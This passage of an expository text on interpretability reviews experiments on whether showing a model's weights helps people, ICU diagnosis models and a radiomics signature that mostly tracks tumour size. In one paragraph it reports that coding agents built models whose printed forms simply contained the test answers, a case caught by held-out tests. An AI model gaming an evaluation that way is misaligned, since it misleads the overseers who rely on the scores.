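Only experiments with people can show whether anyone understands a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 paid online participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

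### One model shown in four ways

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One version of the model used only two of these:

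price = $350,000·bathrooms + $1,000·square feet − $260,000

The other version used all eight features. The researchers gave both versions the same constant and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. They showed participants predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and for the main test they picked apartments for which the two versions' rounded predictions matched. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only which features it used. The four groups therefore had the same facts and predictions, and differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

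The first experiment had 1,250 participants, split about evenly among these groups and a fifth group that had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The averages below are from the version of the paper published in 2021 and cover the first ten of these new apartments, which were ordinary ones.

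| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

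### Simulating the model and taking its advice

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much the best at guessing its predictions. With eight features, visible weights didn't help at all. That group did worst, although the researchers tested it only against the other three groups combined, so it's less certain that it did worse than the groups with hidden weights. (Those groups could still make reasonable guesses because they had already seen the model price other apartments.)

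The two-feature model is very easy to simulate. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the sum is 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = 1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million. Anyone who did this sum would be off by at most $50,000, because of the rounding. The average error was $132,000, which suggests that many participants estimated even though they could have calculated the answer.

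The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but they found no significant difference. People who saw the two-feature weights reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this didn't show in their estimates. Following either model more closely would have made participants' estimates more accurate. The two-feature model's average error on these apartments was under $180,000, whereas participants with a model were off by about $235,000 and those without one by $331,000.

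New York prices are unusual, so the second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided them by ten. The results were much the same, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited another 1,000 people and switched to a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

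Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. The planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one again found no significant difference. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either.

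Saying that visibility had no effect is a slight simplification. When both groups with visible weights are compared with both groups with hidden weights, people gave significantly more weight to the visible models in the third experiment but strayed significantly further from them in the first, by about $12,000, or 1% of the average price. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the two results point in opposite directions, so visibility probably has little consistent effect on whether people take good advice.

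### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice bad predictions. The model adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom even if the apartment gets no bigger, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. One of the two was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both versions of the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

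People who could see the model's weights were worse at catching its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, contrary to the researchers' intuition. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average, while the averages of the other three groups with a model were between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Over both versions of the model, people with visible weights stayed significantly closer to its price than people with hidden weights. The second experiment had the same result. The apartment doesn't exist, so its true price is unknown, but the sale price of its real counterpart suggests that the model's price was far too high.

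For the real apartment, people who could see the model's weights made estimates significantly further from the sale price, but not significantly closer to the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile unless many estimates fell outside the range between the two figures, because within that range, moving an estimate away from the sale price brings it closer to the prediction by the same amount.

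The researchers had found the fault by reading the model's weights, so they knew what kind of apartment to invent. Participants saw the same $350,000 weight on their screens and mostly did not act on it, but they had been asked only what each apartment was worth, not whether the weights were sensible. In the pneumonia project, people found the asthma rule while reviewing the model's rules, not while treating a patient. Visible weights may well help someone check a model and still hinder someone using it on a particular case.

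### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, which makes people less likely to notice that an apartment is odd when there are more numbers on the screen. The other is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess at the model's prediction. People who could see the two-feature weights guessed the model's high price fairly accurately. People who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model's price would account for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a lower anchor.

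The third experiment fits this account. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model at all, and later had their own first estimate in view. Visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistakes. (The researchers put all the first estimates at the start because of a small trial in which people saw the model after each apartment. Those who could see the two-feature weights began to price later apartments much as the model did, before they had seen its predictions.)

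The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was a more direct test. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the step of guessing its prediction, which removed that anchor. Half the participants also got a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. There were two odd apartments, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. These are the average estimates:

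| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Weights visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights stayed about $110,000 closer to the model's price for both apartments than people who didn't. With the warning, this difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one.

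Anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation, because these participants never made one. Overload could explain the result, but a simpler possibility is that people find a price more convincing when they can see how it adds up, until a warning gives them a reason to doubt it. Overload alone also doesn't explain the first experiment, where the group with eight visible weights had the most on their screens but the group with two visible weights stayed closest to the bad price. Anchoring is needed to explain that difference. The researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right. The evidence is much clearer that visible weights did harm in three of the four experiments and that a warning removed most of that harm.

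The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, and showing the weights only on request. The fourth experiment supports the warning, and the third is at least consistent with asking for an estimate first. The researchers did not test showing the weights only on request.

Other studies suggest that the effect of the number of features depends on the task. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) describes models that add a readable contribution from each feature to a remainder from a black box. People rated a model with six readable contributions and a remainder of 10% of the prediction as easier to understand than a linear model with 14 features. The rating fell when the remainder rose to 40%. These ratings measure how easy a model seems, which may differ from how well people can use it. *Challenging common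 interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people could tell which model was more accurate (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

### Features that everyone understood

The apartment experiments varied the number of features and whether people could see the weights. They did not vary the meaning of the features, which were all familiar to anyone who has looked for a home, such as the number of bathrooms. They also did not really vary the model's structure, because the "black box" was the same weighted sum with its weights hidden.

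Even with familiar features, not every weight made sense. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on total rooms because it already included bedrooms and bathrooms as features. The researchers suspect that some participants took the negative weight for a mistake.

An experiment could test the effect of feature meaning directly by showing some participants the same apartment model rewritten in mixtures of its features, like u and v in the loan example. A fuller version would also vary the model's structure. No published experiment seems to do this.

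In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed people short sets of rules about imaginary aliens, along with an input and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Some rule sets defined a named concept, such as "windy" for an alien that was checking the news or coughing. Others repeated "checking the news or coughing" wherever it was needed. The rule sets had one to five new concepts, and each number of concepts had a named and an unnamed version, which made ten questions. In a separate experiment, the rule sets had two, six or ten lines.

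Extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms did. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, but participants seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simpler ones that each defined a concept. A concept like "windy" is an engineered feature with a readable name but no natural meaning. Knowing about wind doesn't help a reader with coughing aliens, so it's not surprising that the name saves little effort. A name for something readers already understood might save more. Narayanan and colleagues mention an experiment by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made a program quicker to work through.

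The researchers also compared two subjects, food and medicine, using rules of exactly the same form. They tried to make the drug names as easy as the food names, so this was not really a test of familiar against unfamiliar features. The antibiotics were called Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin, and participants had a dictionary of all the categories. The researchers used aliens to stop people from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine. This makes the experiment a clean test of whether people can follow rules, but it also removes the main advantage of meaningful features, which is that readers can use what they know to judge whether a rule is plausible.

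Apart from field studies with child welfare screeners, research on the features themselves is thin. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) looked for earlier work that measured how interpretable features are and found only some, including a survey of 35 online workers. It also reports a finding that features chosen by people did not necessarily help human classifiers more than features chosen by a model. If that holds up, people who choose features can't rely only on their own sense of what will be clear to others.

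### A language model as the reader

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so large comparisons usually leave people out. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods on 216 datasets, using structural stand-ins for interpretability such as the number of features in a linear model or the size of a tree. It also assigns each method one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency, labeling linear regression as decomposable. But Lipton's definition of decomposability requires meaningful inputs, so the label should depend on the dataset as well as the method. Under the paper's scheme, logistic regression on the anonymous components V1 to V28 would also count as decomposable.

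In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the human reader with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions. They were designing statistical tools for AI agents that analyse data, so they wanted models whose printed descriptions those agents could use. Their score is the share of tests in which a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers a question correctly after reading only the printed form of a fitted model.

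For one test, they generate data from the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature, x₂, that has no effect. A linear model fitted to these data prints as

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

The language model then has to work out the fitted model's prediction for x₀ = 2 when the other two features are zero. The answer is 2.98·2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and a program marks the reply right or wrong, with some tolerance. The 200 tests also include identifying the most important feature, describing how a prediction changes with an input, and finding an input that would produce a given prediction. In the paper's illustration, the language model passed three of four tests on a similar linear model and failed the one that required working backwards, although the printed formula contained all the information it needed.

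Singh and colleagues then had coding agents write new kinds of model, over and over, to improve both this score and accuracy on 65 datasets. The agents could use 43 of the tests, and the researchers kept the other 157 back. This turned out to be a sensible precaution. Some of the new models scored well on the first set because their printed forms simply contained the answers, and their scores dropped on the tests that the agents had not seen. Here are some results on those 157 tests:

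| Model | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 49% |
| Small decision tree (HSTree) | 66% |
| Ordinary linear regression | 69% |
| HingeEBM, written by an agent | 71% |
| HingeGAM, written by an agent | 78% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, written by an agent | 80% |

Short formulas and small trees do well, and HingeEBM was nearly as accurate as TabPFN. The explainable boosting machine does much worse than linear regression, even though it is a packaged version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Doctors saw that model as graphs, but a language model that reads only text gets long lists of numbers that grow with the data. The best new models limit how much they print.

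Some of them achieve this by printing something simpler than what they compute. HingeEBM, for example, prints a single slope for each feature but makes its predictions with a more detailed function. In Lipton's terms, the printed formula is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to transparency. A high score shows that a language model can get approximately correct answers from the printed text, but the text may still leave out part of how the model it describes works.

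The scores seem useful for their original purpose. When four AI agents could use ten of the new models to analyse 13 real datasets, the average ratings of their work rose by 8% to 73%, though another language model gave the ratings. The scores also don't depend much on which language model does the reading. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 gave scores that correlated with the originals at 0.83 and 0.85.

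It is unknown whether these tests predict human understanding, and Singh and colleagues leave the question to future studies with people. There are good reasons to expect the test results to differ from how well people understand the models. Some of the tests involve models with 20 features, whereas seeing the weights of just eight didn't help the apartment participants, and a curve that is awkward as text can be easy to read as a graph. Most of the questions also involve simulating the model, and in the apartment experiments the people who were best at simulating it stayed closest to its bad price. The features in the tests also have labels like x₀ and x₁ instead of meaningful names. The loan formula 3a + b would probably get much the same score as 2.83u + 1.41v, although a lender can question the weights only in the first.

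## Intensive-care diagnosis: a network on raw measurements against a linear model on engineered ones

Lipton claims that linear models can approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by giving up decomposability. A recurrent network processes a series of measurements one step at a time and carries information forward from each step to the next. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) reports the single experiment on which this claim rests. The experiment used the records of children in intensive care to compare a recurrent network given hourly measurements with a linear model given hundreds of summaries of those measurements.

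### The children's records

The data cover 10,401 stays of at least 12 hours in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The 13 measurements are systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood oxygen, oxygen concentration in inhaled air, carbon dioxide in exhaled air, blood glucose, blood pH, urine output, a coma score, and how fast blood returns to the skin after the skin is pressed.

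The models had to identify 128 diagnoses, ranging from scoliosis, found in 14% of stays, to conditions found in about one in 200. The average child had 2.2 of them. Doctors assigned the diagnoses during or after the stay, and the models used the whole record, so the task was to identify diagnoses in hindsight rather than give early warning.

Even the "raw" inputs involve some engineering. The researchers divided each stay into hours and averaged the readings within each hour. They scaled every measurement from 0 to 1, using ranges set by experts, and corrected heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure for age and sex.

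The hourly grid has many gaps. Heart rate is missing in 3% of hours and glucose in 93%, and in 57% of stays nobody measured exhaled carbon dioxide at all. The researchers tried filling the gaps with zeros, and also with the last earlier reading (or the median if there was none). In some versions they added a flag for each value as an extra feature, set to 1 if the value was filled in and 0 if it was measured.

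### Twelve summaries of one heart rate

Logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every child, however long the stay. For the raw version, the researchers gave it the hourly values from three 12-hour stretches, one each at the beginning, middle and end of the stay, for a total of 468 values plus 468 flags.

For the engineered version, they calculated 12 summaries of each measurement over four periods: the whole stay, the first 12 hours, the last 12 hours and the time in between. Suppose a child's heart rate over five hours is 110, 120, 160, 140 and 130 beats a minute. These are the 12 summaries, in ordinary units:

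| Summary | Value | Meaning of a positive weight, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 110 | A fast heart at the start points to the diagnosis |
| Last reading | 130 | A fast heart at the end points to it |
| Last minus first | 20 | A rise over the period points to it |
| Maximum | 160 | A high peak points to it, however brief |
| Minimum | 110 | A heart that never slows down points to it |
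| Mean | 132 | A heart that is fast on average points to it |
| Median | 130 | A heart that is fast in a typical hour points to it |
| 25th percentile | 120 | A heart that is fast even in its slower hours points to it |
| 75th percentile | 140 | A heart that is very fast in its faster hours points to it |
| Standard deviation | 17.2 | An unsteady heart rate points to it |
| Slope of the best-fitting line | 6 per hour | An upward trend points to it |
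| Intercept of that line | 120 | A high starting point on the fitted line points to it |

The full linear model has 1,040 features, with a separate set of weights for each diagnosis. Of these, 624 are summaries of the measurements, with 12 summaries for each of 13 measurements in each of four periods. The other 416 describe gaps in the measurements, such as whether anyone took the measurement at all, the share of hours in which it is missing, how often it switches between present and missing, and how far into the stay the first and last readings came. The paper counts eight of these gap features per measurement and period but describes only six or seven.

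### How the network reads a stay

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Every hour it receives the 13 values and, in the best version, their 13 flags. These go to a layer of 128 memory cells, each of which stores a number, s. A cell updates its number as follows:

1. It calculates a candidate value g, between −1 and 1, from a weighted sum of the hour's inputs and the previous hour's outputs of all 128 cells.
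2. It calculates three "gates" from the same quantities with different weights. Each gate is between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old number to keep, the input gate i how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate o how much of the result to pass on.
3. It stores s = f·(old s) + i·g.
4. It outputs h = o·tanh(s), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

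For example, if a cell holds 0.8 and has f = 0.9, i = 0.2, g = 0.5 and o = 0.5, its new number is 0.9·0.8 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.82, and its output is 0.5·tanh(0.82) ≈ 0.34. A second layer of 128 cells does the same with the first layer's outputs. After the last hour, the network feeds the second layer's outputs into 128 logistic regressions, one for each diagnosis.

Each of these steps is simple, but there are many of them. The layer sizes imply that about 211,000 weights and biases contribute to each diagnosis, and the network reuses nearly all of them every hour. The linear model has 1,041 weights per diagnosis, including the constant.

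### How close the linear model came

The table gives the AUC averaged over the 128 diagnoses, and the average number of correct diagnoses among a model's top ten suggestions. Because each child has few diagnoses, even a perfect model would average only about 2.3 correct out of ten.

| Model | Inputs | AUC | Correct in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Hourly values carried forward, with flags | 0.744 | 1.05 |
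| Logistic regression | 624 summaries | 0.771 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | All 1,040 engineered features | 0.775 | 1.17 |
| Feed-forward network | All 1,040 engineered features | 0.816 | 1.20 |
| LSTM | Hourly values with zeros in the gaps, with flags | 0.825 | 1.22 |

The engineered features closed 38% of the AUC gap between logistic regression and the LSTM, and 71% of the gap in correct suggestions. The paper gives no margins of error. Differences of about 0.01 in AUC may be due to chance, because the test set had only about a thousand stays, with perhaps five cases of the rarest diagnoses.

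The feed-forward network, which has no memory, is the most informative comparison. It used the same features as the best linear model but came much closer to the LSTM's performance. The summary features had therefore kept most of the useful information, but the linear model couldn't use it with a weighted sum, which can't, for example, let the effect of a fast heart rate depend on blood pressure.

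More summaries of the same kind would probably not have helped much. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Elkan and colleagues, 2015) used the same records with only 143 summaries, each covering the whole stay, and its logistic regression scored 0.764. The later study added about 900 features and scored 0.011 higher, although it also changed how it filled gaps in the data.

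### How much decomposability was lost

The 2015 paper says that the summaries follow the example of severity-of-illness scores and capture what clinicians look for in critical illness, such as extremes and trends. A maximum heart rate surely has a natural meaning for an intensive-care doctor, even if some clinicians would rather see the raw signal than an average.

Some of the other features are much harder to interpret. One is the standard deviation of the flags, which is 0.3 whether a measurement is missing in 10% of hours or in 90%. The standard deviation peaks at 50%, so a positive weight means a moderate rate of measurement points to the diagnosis. Another is the time of the first reading as a fraction of the stay. A two-hour wait counts as 0.17 in a 12-hour stay and 0.008 in a ten-day stay.

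The weights are a bigger problem than the features. Suppose that only the last heart-rate reading matters for some diagnosis, so that the score is 3·last. The following formula gives the same score for every child:

1·first + 2·last + 1·(last − first)

The researchers trained logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the three features are on the same scale, this penalty favors the longer formula, because 1² + 2² + 1² = 6 is less than 3² = 9. A doctor who saw the weight of 1 on the first reading would conclude that a fast heart rate on admission points to the diagnosis, although its effect cancels out. All three features are easy to understand, but the difference can't change while the first and last readings stay fixed, so its weight has no meaning by itself. The intercept is similarly redundant when the readings are complete. In the example, it equals the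 mean minus twice the slope (132 − 2·6 = 120).

Part of this loss is avoidable, since leaving out the difference would take no information from the model. The linear model on hourly values was also probably no easier to read. One of its weights gives the effect of a higher heart rate in the seventh hour if the rates in the sixth and eighth hours stay the same. For glucose, most neighbouring hours contain the same reading carried forward. A doctor would probably find a weight on the day's highest glucose more natural.

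Lipton and colleagues think the network has an advantage because its inputs are intelligible, which allows post-hoc explanations. But the linear model starts from the same 13 measurements, and the rules for summarising them are mostly public. A doctor can change a few hours of glucose readings, have a program recalculate the summaries, and see how the score changes, as with the network. Users of the card-fraud components V1 to V28 can't do this because they don't have the rule that produced them.

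The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than Lipton's. The linear model became harder to read as the researchers added features, mostly because so many of them overlapped, but it remained far easier to break down into its parts than the network. The linear model's main weakness was its accuracy. The study did not ask any doctors to interpret either model, so this judgement about readability rests on the formulas alone.

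### Missing values as evidence

Staff order tests because of what they see or suspect, so a gap in the record can be informative. An LSTM that received only the flags marking missing measurements had an average AUC of 0.783, slightly higher than the 0.775 of the linear model with all 1,040 features. However, the linear model made better top-ten suggestions. For children with end-stage kidney disease on dialysis, the flags alone gave an AUC of 0.904 and the measurements alone gave 0.855, on perhaps 25 test cases.

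A flag does much less in a linear model than in a network. In a linear model, glucose contributes w·x + θ·m to the score, where x is the glucose value and m is the flag. If glucose is missing and the gap is filled with a zero, the contribution is θ, the same as for a glucose value of θ/w. With w = 4 and θ = 1, the model treats every missing value as 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. The flag therefore only lets training choose a substitute value, which is the same for every child. A network can use the rest of the record to distinguish between kinds of gap. Lipton and colleagues suggest that one child's heart rate might be missing because the child went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency. With zeros in the gaps, flags raised the LSTM's AUC from 0.813 to 0.825, but they hardly changed the results of logistic regression on hourly values.

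The LSTM may have detected gaps even without flags. Unlike the other models, it did better when gaps were filled with zeros than with values carried forward, and the researchers suspect that it learned to recognise an exact zero as a missing value. If so, its "heart rate" input partly recorded whether anyone had measured the heart rate, much like the zeros in the pneumonia database.

A flag is easy to read, but it reflects the staff's behaviour as well as the patient's condition. This creates the same danger as the asthma rule, which Lipton and colleagues cite. If doctors relied on the model and ordered fewer tests, the flags would no longer mean what they meant in training. The researchers also note that doctors themselves learn from which tests their colleagues ordered, and doubt that anyone could remove this information completely.

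How much the gaps reveal depends on the dataset. Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026), in *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, trained boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on the pattern of gaps alone. The AUC was 0.942 for sepsis in one dataset, but only about 0.70 for death in two others. (The sepsis figure may owe something to the length of each record, which the layout of the flags roughly gives away.)

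### The accuracy gap in 2026

Researchers still use summaries like those in the 2016 study, and the gap between logistic regression and networks now varies widely. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) predicted in-hospital deaths among adults who had spent 48 hours in intensive care. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on 19 intensive-care tasks, including predicting death, low blood pressure and the start of ventilation. In the table, logistic regression and boosted trees use summaries, while the networks take the time series itself as input.

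| Task | Logistic regression | Best network of its kind | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after 48 hours (Uddin and colleagues, recurrent network) | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Death, 2012 challenge data (Nie and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.857 |
| Death, MIMIC-III data (Nie and colleagues) | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| Sepsis (Nie and colleagues) | 0.795 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| Average of 19 tasks (Lyu and colleagues, task-specific networks) | 0.791 | 0.782 | 0.834 |

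Nie and colleagues took the networks' scores from earlier papers, so small differences in those rows mean little. Lyu and colleagues' task-specific networks were small and mostly used fixed settings. On a basic set of 55 kinds of record entry, they scored 0.769 against logistic regression's 0.749, but they gained less than logistic regression did from thousands more kinds. Lyu and colleagues also trained a much larger network to continue patients' records, then used it to simulate 50 possible futures for each patient. It scored 0.836, level with boosted trees.

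Networks still clearly perform better on some problems. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, beat logistic regression and boosted trees on six of eight outcomes, by 0.01 to 0.11.

Boosted trees trained on the summaries match or beat the networks in every row of the table. Like the feed-forward network in 2016, they show that the summaries contain enough information and that the weighted sum limits logistic regression. But boosted trees are also hard to read. An additive model like the one for pneumonia might recover some of the lost accuracy and still let doctors inspect a curve for each summary, but none of these comparisons includes one.

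Engineered features can also make a linear model more accurate with fewer inputs. On the 2012 challenge data, Nie and colleagues first gave logistic regression each patient's series with missing values filled in, about 8,000 inputs, and its AUC was at best 0.732. When they gave it four summaries of each of 37 measurements, or 148 inputs, its AUC was 0.843. For sepsis, however, the summaries lowered its AUC from 0.834 to 0.795.

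Lipton and colleagues expected hand-made features to be less useful on other datasets than a network would be. The same kinds of summary have remained useful, as all three of these intensive-care studies use similar ones, but the weights may not transfer. When Uddin and colleagues applied their models to 205 other hospitals without retraining, logistic regression fell to 0.729 and boosted trees only to 0.819. They did not test the recurrent network there, but a different network that represents each stay as a graph scored 0.809. One possible reason for the linear model's larger drop is that it used missing-value flags and counts of measurements, and the other hospitals tested less often. Staff there measured lactate in 36% of stays, for example, compared with 68% at the original hospital. This can't be the whole explanation, because the boosted trees had access to the same information about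 missing measurements.

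## A four-feature tumour signature that turned out to measure tumour size

The linear model for intensive care was hard to read mainly because so many of its 1,040 engineered features overlapped. In 2014, Hugo Aerts and colleagues published a much smaller model that uses a scan of a tumour to predict how long the patient will live. It is a weighted sum of four engineered features, each with a descriptive name. A 2019 re-analysis found that the model mostly measures the tumour's size, although Aerts and colleagues had taken it as a measure of how varied the tissue inside the tumour is.

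The model comes from radiomics, a field in which researchers compute hundreds of features from medical images and use them for prediction. Putz and Fietkau (2021) review the case in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*. They call the 2014 paper a landmark study and note that other researchers had cited it more than a thousand times.

### From 440 features to four

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices made up of small boxes called voxels. Each voxel has a number for the density of the tissue there, shown on screen as a shade of grey. Doctors outline the tumour on the slices, and a program computes features from the outline and the voxels inside it.

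Aerts and colleagues computed 440 features in four groups. Intensity features summarise the voxel values regardless of position. Shape features depend only on the tumour's outline. Texture features depend on how the voxel values are arranged. Wavelet features are intensity and texture features recomputed on copies of the scan filtered to emphasise coarse or fine detail.

The researchers first looked for features with stable values. They used scans of 31 lung cancer patients who were scanned twice, about 15 minutes apart, and scans of 21 patients whose tumours five oncologists had outlined separately. They kept the 100 features that were most stable across the two tests, measured how well each one predicted survival among 422 lung cancer patients in Maastricht, and chose the best predictor from each of the four feature groups. These were energy (intensity), compactness (shape), grey-level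 nonuniformity (texture) and a wavelet version of grey-level nonuniformity.

They combined the four in a Cox regression, the standard linear model for survival times:

h(t) = h₀(t)·exp(w₁·energy + w₂·compactness + w₃·nonuniformity + w₄·wavelet nonuniformity)

Here h(t) is the predicted death rate at time t among patients like this one who are still alive, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share. The exponent is a weighted sum of the features. If a feature has a weight of 0.1, raising the feature by one unit multiplies the predicted death rate by e^0.1, or about 1.11, at every time t.

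### What the four features compute

The formulas below follow PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, the documentation of the open-source program used in the 2019 re-analysis.

Energy is the sum of the squared voxel values:

energy = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

Suppose a tumour has 1,000 voxels, each with the value 40. Its energy is 1,000·40² = 1.6 million. A tumour of the same tissue with 2,000 voxels has an energy of 3.2 million, although both tumours are the same shade of grey throughout. Energy can also double without any change in the tumour, because a scan with slices half as thick divides the same tissue into twice as many voxels.

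Negative CT values cause another problem. Fat has a value of about −100 and muscle about 50, so after squaring, a voxel of fat counts four times as much as a voxel of muscle. PyRadiomics lets users add a constant such as 2,000 to every value before squaring. Fat then contributes 3.6 million per voxel and muscle 4.2 million, which puts them in the right order but makes energy little more than a count of voxels. The documentation warns that energy is "volume-confounded" and that a larger constant makes this worse.

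Compactness compares the tumour's volume V with its surface area A:

compactness = 36π·V²/A³

A sphere scores 1, a cube about 0.52, and a tumour with many bulges and spikes scores less. Size cancels out of this formula because doubling every length multiplies both V² and A³ by 64.

Grey-level nonuniformity takes more steps. The program first sorts the voxel values into a limited number of grey levels. It then looks along straight lines through the tumour for runs, which are unbroken stretches of voxels at the same level. If N is the total number of runs and rᵢ is the number of runs at grey level i, then

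nonuniformity = (r₁² + r₂² + …)/N

The documentation has an example image of 5 by 5 pixels with five grey levels. Read horizontally, it has 17 runs, with 2, 4, 6, 2 and 3 at the five levels. Its nonuniformity is (4 + 16 + 36 + 4 + 9)/17 = 4.06.

The formula can also be written as N·(p₁² + p₂² + …), where pᵢ is the share of runs at level i. The part in brackets describes how the runs are distributed over the grey levels. The factor N grows with the size of the image. A normalised version of the feature, which PyRadiomics also offers, drops N and keeps only the part in brackets. Here are both versions for the example image and three variations on it:

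| Image | Horizontal runs | Nonuniformity | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 17 | 4.06 | 0.24 |
| The same 25 pixels in random order (average) | about 21 | about 4.8 | about 0.23 |
| Two copies of the example, one above the other | 34 | 8.12 | 0.24 |
| 25 pixels of a single grey | 5 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the image changes its nonuniformity by less than a fifth, while adding a second copy doubles it. The name is also misleading because "nonuniformity" refers to how unevenly the runs are spread over the grey levels. As the last row shows, a completely uniform image therefore has a higher nonuniformity than the varied one, and the highest possible normalised score. The documentation describes low values as a sign of similar intensities, which is the opposite of what happens with these images.

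The fourth feature applies the same formula to a filtered scan. A wavelet filter splits an image along each of its three axes into a coarse part, roughly the average of neighbouring voxels, and a fine part, roughly the difference between them. The signature uses the HLH version, which keeps the fine part along the first and third axes and the coarse part along the second. Few doctors could say what a high value of this feature looks like on a scan, but a bigger tumour still has more runs.

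### Validation and the original interpretation

Aerts and colleagues fixed the model's weights using the Maastricht lung patients, then tested it on three other groups. They measured its accuracy with the concordance index, which extends the AUC to survival times and uses the same scale. The index is the share of patient pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died first, counting only pairs where it is known who that was. For example, a pair counts if one patient died after ten months and the other was still alive after two years. The pair is left out if the second patient dropped out of the study after six months, because nobody knows who died first.

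The signature scored 0.65 for 225 lung cancer patients in Nijmegen, which means it ranked about two in three pairs of patients correctly. It scored 0.69 for each of two groups with head and neck cancer, 136 patients in Maastricht and 95 in Amsterdam. That was impressive because its training data included no head and neck tumours. Putz and Fietkau report that later studies validated the signature on three more datasets.

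The researchers concluded that the signature captured heterogeneity, or variation within the tumour. This was biologically plausible, because a tumour can contain several populations of cells with different mutations, which makes it harder to treat. A biopsy samples only a small part of the tumour, so a scan that measured this variation across all of it, without surgery, would be very useful. In another 89 lung cancer patients, both nonuniformity features correlated with the activity of genes involved in cell division, and the researchers took this to mean that more heterogeneous tumours grow faster.

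All of this evidence would also fit a signature that measures tumour size. Large tumours are more dangerous in both the lung and the throat, whichever make of scanner is used, and their cells may well divide fastest. Successful predictions for new patients confirm that a feature is related to survival, but they can't show which property of the tumour it measures.

### Shuffling the voxels

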